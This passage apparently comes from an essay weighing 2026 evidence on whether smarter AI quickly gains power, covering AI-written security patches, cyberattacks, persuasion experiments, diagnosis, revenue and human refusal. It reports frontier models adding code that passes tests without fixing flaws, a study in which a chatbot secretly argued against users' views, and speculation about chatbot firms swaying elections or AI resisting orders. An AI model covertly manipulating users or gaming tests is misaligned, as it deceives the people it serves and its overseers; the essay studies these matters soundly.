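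Unlike waiting for cells to grow, checking a report and writing a fix are mental work done at a computer, so AI may eventually be able to clear the backlog it created. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom produced a complete fix. They often blocked one way of attacking the software and left another open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases are a small sample, and newer models have come out since. If AI becomes able to write reliable fixes, much of this bottleneck could disappear quickly.

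Fixing software flaws would still take some time, because a maintainer who accepts a fix is vouching for it to everyone who uses the software, and people then have to install it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, can't always be fixed within weeks. But starting in January 2027, the company is cutting the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. The 90-day period was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, and AI has made that assumption much less safe.

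Attackers have an easier task than defenders because they need only one working flaw and nobody's approval. If greater intelligence quickly turns into power anywhere, it should do so in cyberattacks. In May, Anthropic described an attack, built by its Mythos Preview model, that would have let someone run a perfect imitation of a bank's website. Maintainers had already fixed the flaw it used.

So far, though, attacks have risen far less than discoveries. According to VulnCheck figures quoted by METR, the number of disclosed flaws was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used was only 10% higher. VulnCheck also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them. These figures offer limited reassurance, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its discovery, and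 the counts include only attacks that somebody noticed. Criminals may also have had more old flaws than they could use, in which case a larger supply of new ones wouldn't help them much.

### Persuasion and its audience

Persuasion requires a willing listener but no laboratory or factory. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

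The AI's advantage over the experts seems to have come from speed. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. The advantage is still real, because nobody will slow the AI down outside an experiment. But producing facts faster than the other person can type is a more ordinary skill than the insight into human weakness that people sometimes imagine a superintelligence would have.

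The participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. After eight weeks, the secret arguments had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

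The effect may be small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If the subject came up for a few minutes in eight weeks, the chatbot had little opportunity to persuade anyone. But most real attempts at persuasion would have equally little opportunity. Velez and colleagues also point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, and they conclude that experiments which assign people to such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies.

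The effect of open conversations on public opinion depends on how many people agree to have them. If one conversation moves opinion by 21 points among those who have it, but only one person in 21 agrees, opinion across the whole population moves by about 1 point, the same as if everybody had been secretly argued with.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for signs that AI persuasion is working in the real world and finds none, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Its subtitle says AIs "can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen". *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) likewise says real influence may be harder to achieve than success in an experiment.

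That is good evidence that a persuasive AI could not easily persuade a whole country, but it is weaker evidence against two other dangers. First, a shift of one percentage point among 100 million voters is a million people, enough to decide a close election, and the company that runs a popular chatbot could attempt this without anyone's agreement. Second, an AI that needed only a few accomplices for a crime would not have to change average opinion.

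### Diagnosis and treatment

Medicine starts with thought but also depends on many other things. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's diagnostic system with generalist doctors on simulated cases, in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

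These differences are large, but simulated patients are easier to work with than real ones because they answer every question and don't need hospital beds. A generalist baffled by a real patient would also usually ask a specialist.

A correct diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it and a treatment exists. Among 100 emergency patients like those in the study, the AI would diagnose 33 more correctly. If a better diagnosis led to a better treatment for half of those, about 16 would benefit. If one hospital in ten used the system, the benefit across the country would fall to fewer than 2 patients in every 100. Adoption could well be faster than that, since many doctors already consult chatbots without waiting for their hospitals, but developing treatments that don't yet exist would take longer.

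It is too early for new drugs to provide much evidence either way. If laboratory work, trials and approval took eight years, a perfect drug that AI designed in July 2025 would reach patients only in 2033. We would therefore expect few AI-designed cures in 2026 even if AI were already brilliant at designing them.

### Revenue and output

The AI industry has grown very fast, though whole economies are slower to change. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year. Todd likes revenue as a measure because it is hard to fake. A developer can train a model to do well on a test, but customers will stop paying if the model isn't useful.

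The rising growth rate is weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears to be. OpenAI had been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total would speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $10 million and grows 10-fold:

| Year | First company | Second company | Growth of the total |
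|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $90 million | $10 million | |
| 1 | $315 million | $100 million | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | $1,103 million | $1,000 million | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | $3,859 million | $10,000 million | 6.6-fold |

Neither company ever grows any faster than it did at the start.

Revenue can also grow this fast while barely affecting world output. An industry that earns 0.1% of world output and grows fivefold adds at most 0.4% to output that year. It adds less if customers pay for AI with money they used to spend on something else. A second year of fivefold growth would add as much as 2%, which would be noticeable when world output normally grows by about 3%. As of July 2026, the Stanford researchers who track signs of explosive growth had found no decisive evidence of it.

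Revenue can greatly understate how useful AI is. Todd estimates that AI could do an hour-long programming task for about $0.30 when a person would charge $30. A company that would otherwise have hired the person saves $29.70, which doesn't appear in the AI developer's revenue. If the company would never have paid $30 for the task, it gains less, but the developer's revenue is the same.

The price of computing is another clue. Todd estimated that a leading chip cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run ten AI workers of GPT-5's quality, or about 20 cents an hour for each. An American office worker costs around $50 an hour. If AI could do everything an office worker does, and chips were scarce, companies would bid up the price of chips until AI workers were no longer so cheap. The low price therefore suggests that one more AI worker was worth far less than one more person, at least in the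 spring. But computing, which had been getting about 30% cheaper each year, became 30% more expensive in the four months before Todd wrote.

Even if AI could sustain its own acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, political and regulatory limits could slow down its use considerably.

### People who refuse

Some limits on the power of AI systems are already visible. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. A government department could take the models off the market, however good they were at mathematics or finding security flaws, because Anthropic obeys the law.

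In November, American voters also went against the data centre industry on nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reports in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Companies can usually build elsewhere, so a few dozen local votes affect where data centres are built more than how many are built. If such votes spread, they could slow the growth of compute, and with it the development and use of AI.

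Smaller groups have had mixed success. The curl project can decide which reports it reads, and since 26 October it has accepted reports of less serious flaws only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports. Earlier that month, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release of results, complaining that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. This had no obvious effect, because OpenAI didn't need a mathematician's permission to prove a theorem.

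Refusal works when the people who refuse control something that AI or its developer needs, such as land, legal permission or access to a piece of software. AI currently needs many of these things. The events of 2026 are poor evidence about a much stronger system that needed fewer of them, or that could find somewhere else to run. They also don't show what happens when an AI tries to resist, since the Commerce Department gave its order to a company, which complied. Refusing will probably become harder too. Going without two models for nineteen days is fairly easy while people can use others and still remember how to work without them, but it would be much harder for a country whose hospitals and power stations depended on AI.

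### Which results favour which view

A result favours one view over another only if the two views lead to different expectations. The mathematics favours the view that human ability was nowhere near the limit, and that more intelligence can have large effects very quickly in a field that requires little else. The persuasion experiments also count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubted that AI would be much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. The AI easily beat professionals at getting people to donate to charity, though donating is only a mild example of acting against one's own interests.

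The unfixed flaws and the unsuccessful secret persuasion are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor, or Fukuyama, would have predicted. In both cases, AI did well at the part that required intelligence, but the outcome still depended on people who were busy or not listening. Those who expect smarter AI to become powerful quickly can reasonably reply that today's AI was held back by tasks it does badly, such as writing complete fixes, and that better AI would not have this weakness.

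Ordinary economic growth fits both the view that AI will spread over decades and the view that very little will happen until AI can do nearly everything, with a great deal happening soon afterwards. The lack of AI-designed cures also fits both views, as does the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, because Yudkowsky never argued that an AI of roughly human ability could defy the American government.

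Attacks on computers have risen only slightly, and this is the result hardest to reconcile with the view that intelligence quickly brings power. If that view were right, we would expect a larger rise, because breaking into computers takes mostly thought and no permission, AI has become very good at the first step, and many people would like to do it. Part of the explanation may be that attackers can't yet use the best models freely. If so, attacks should increase as models of that quality become widely available.
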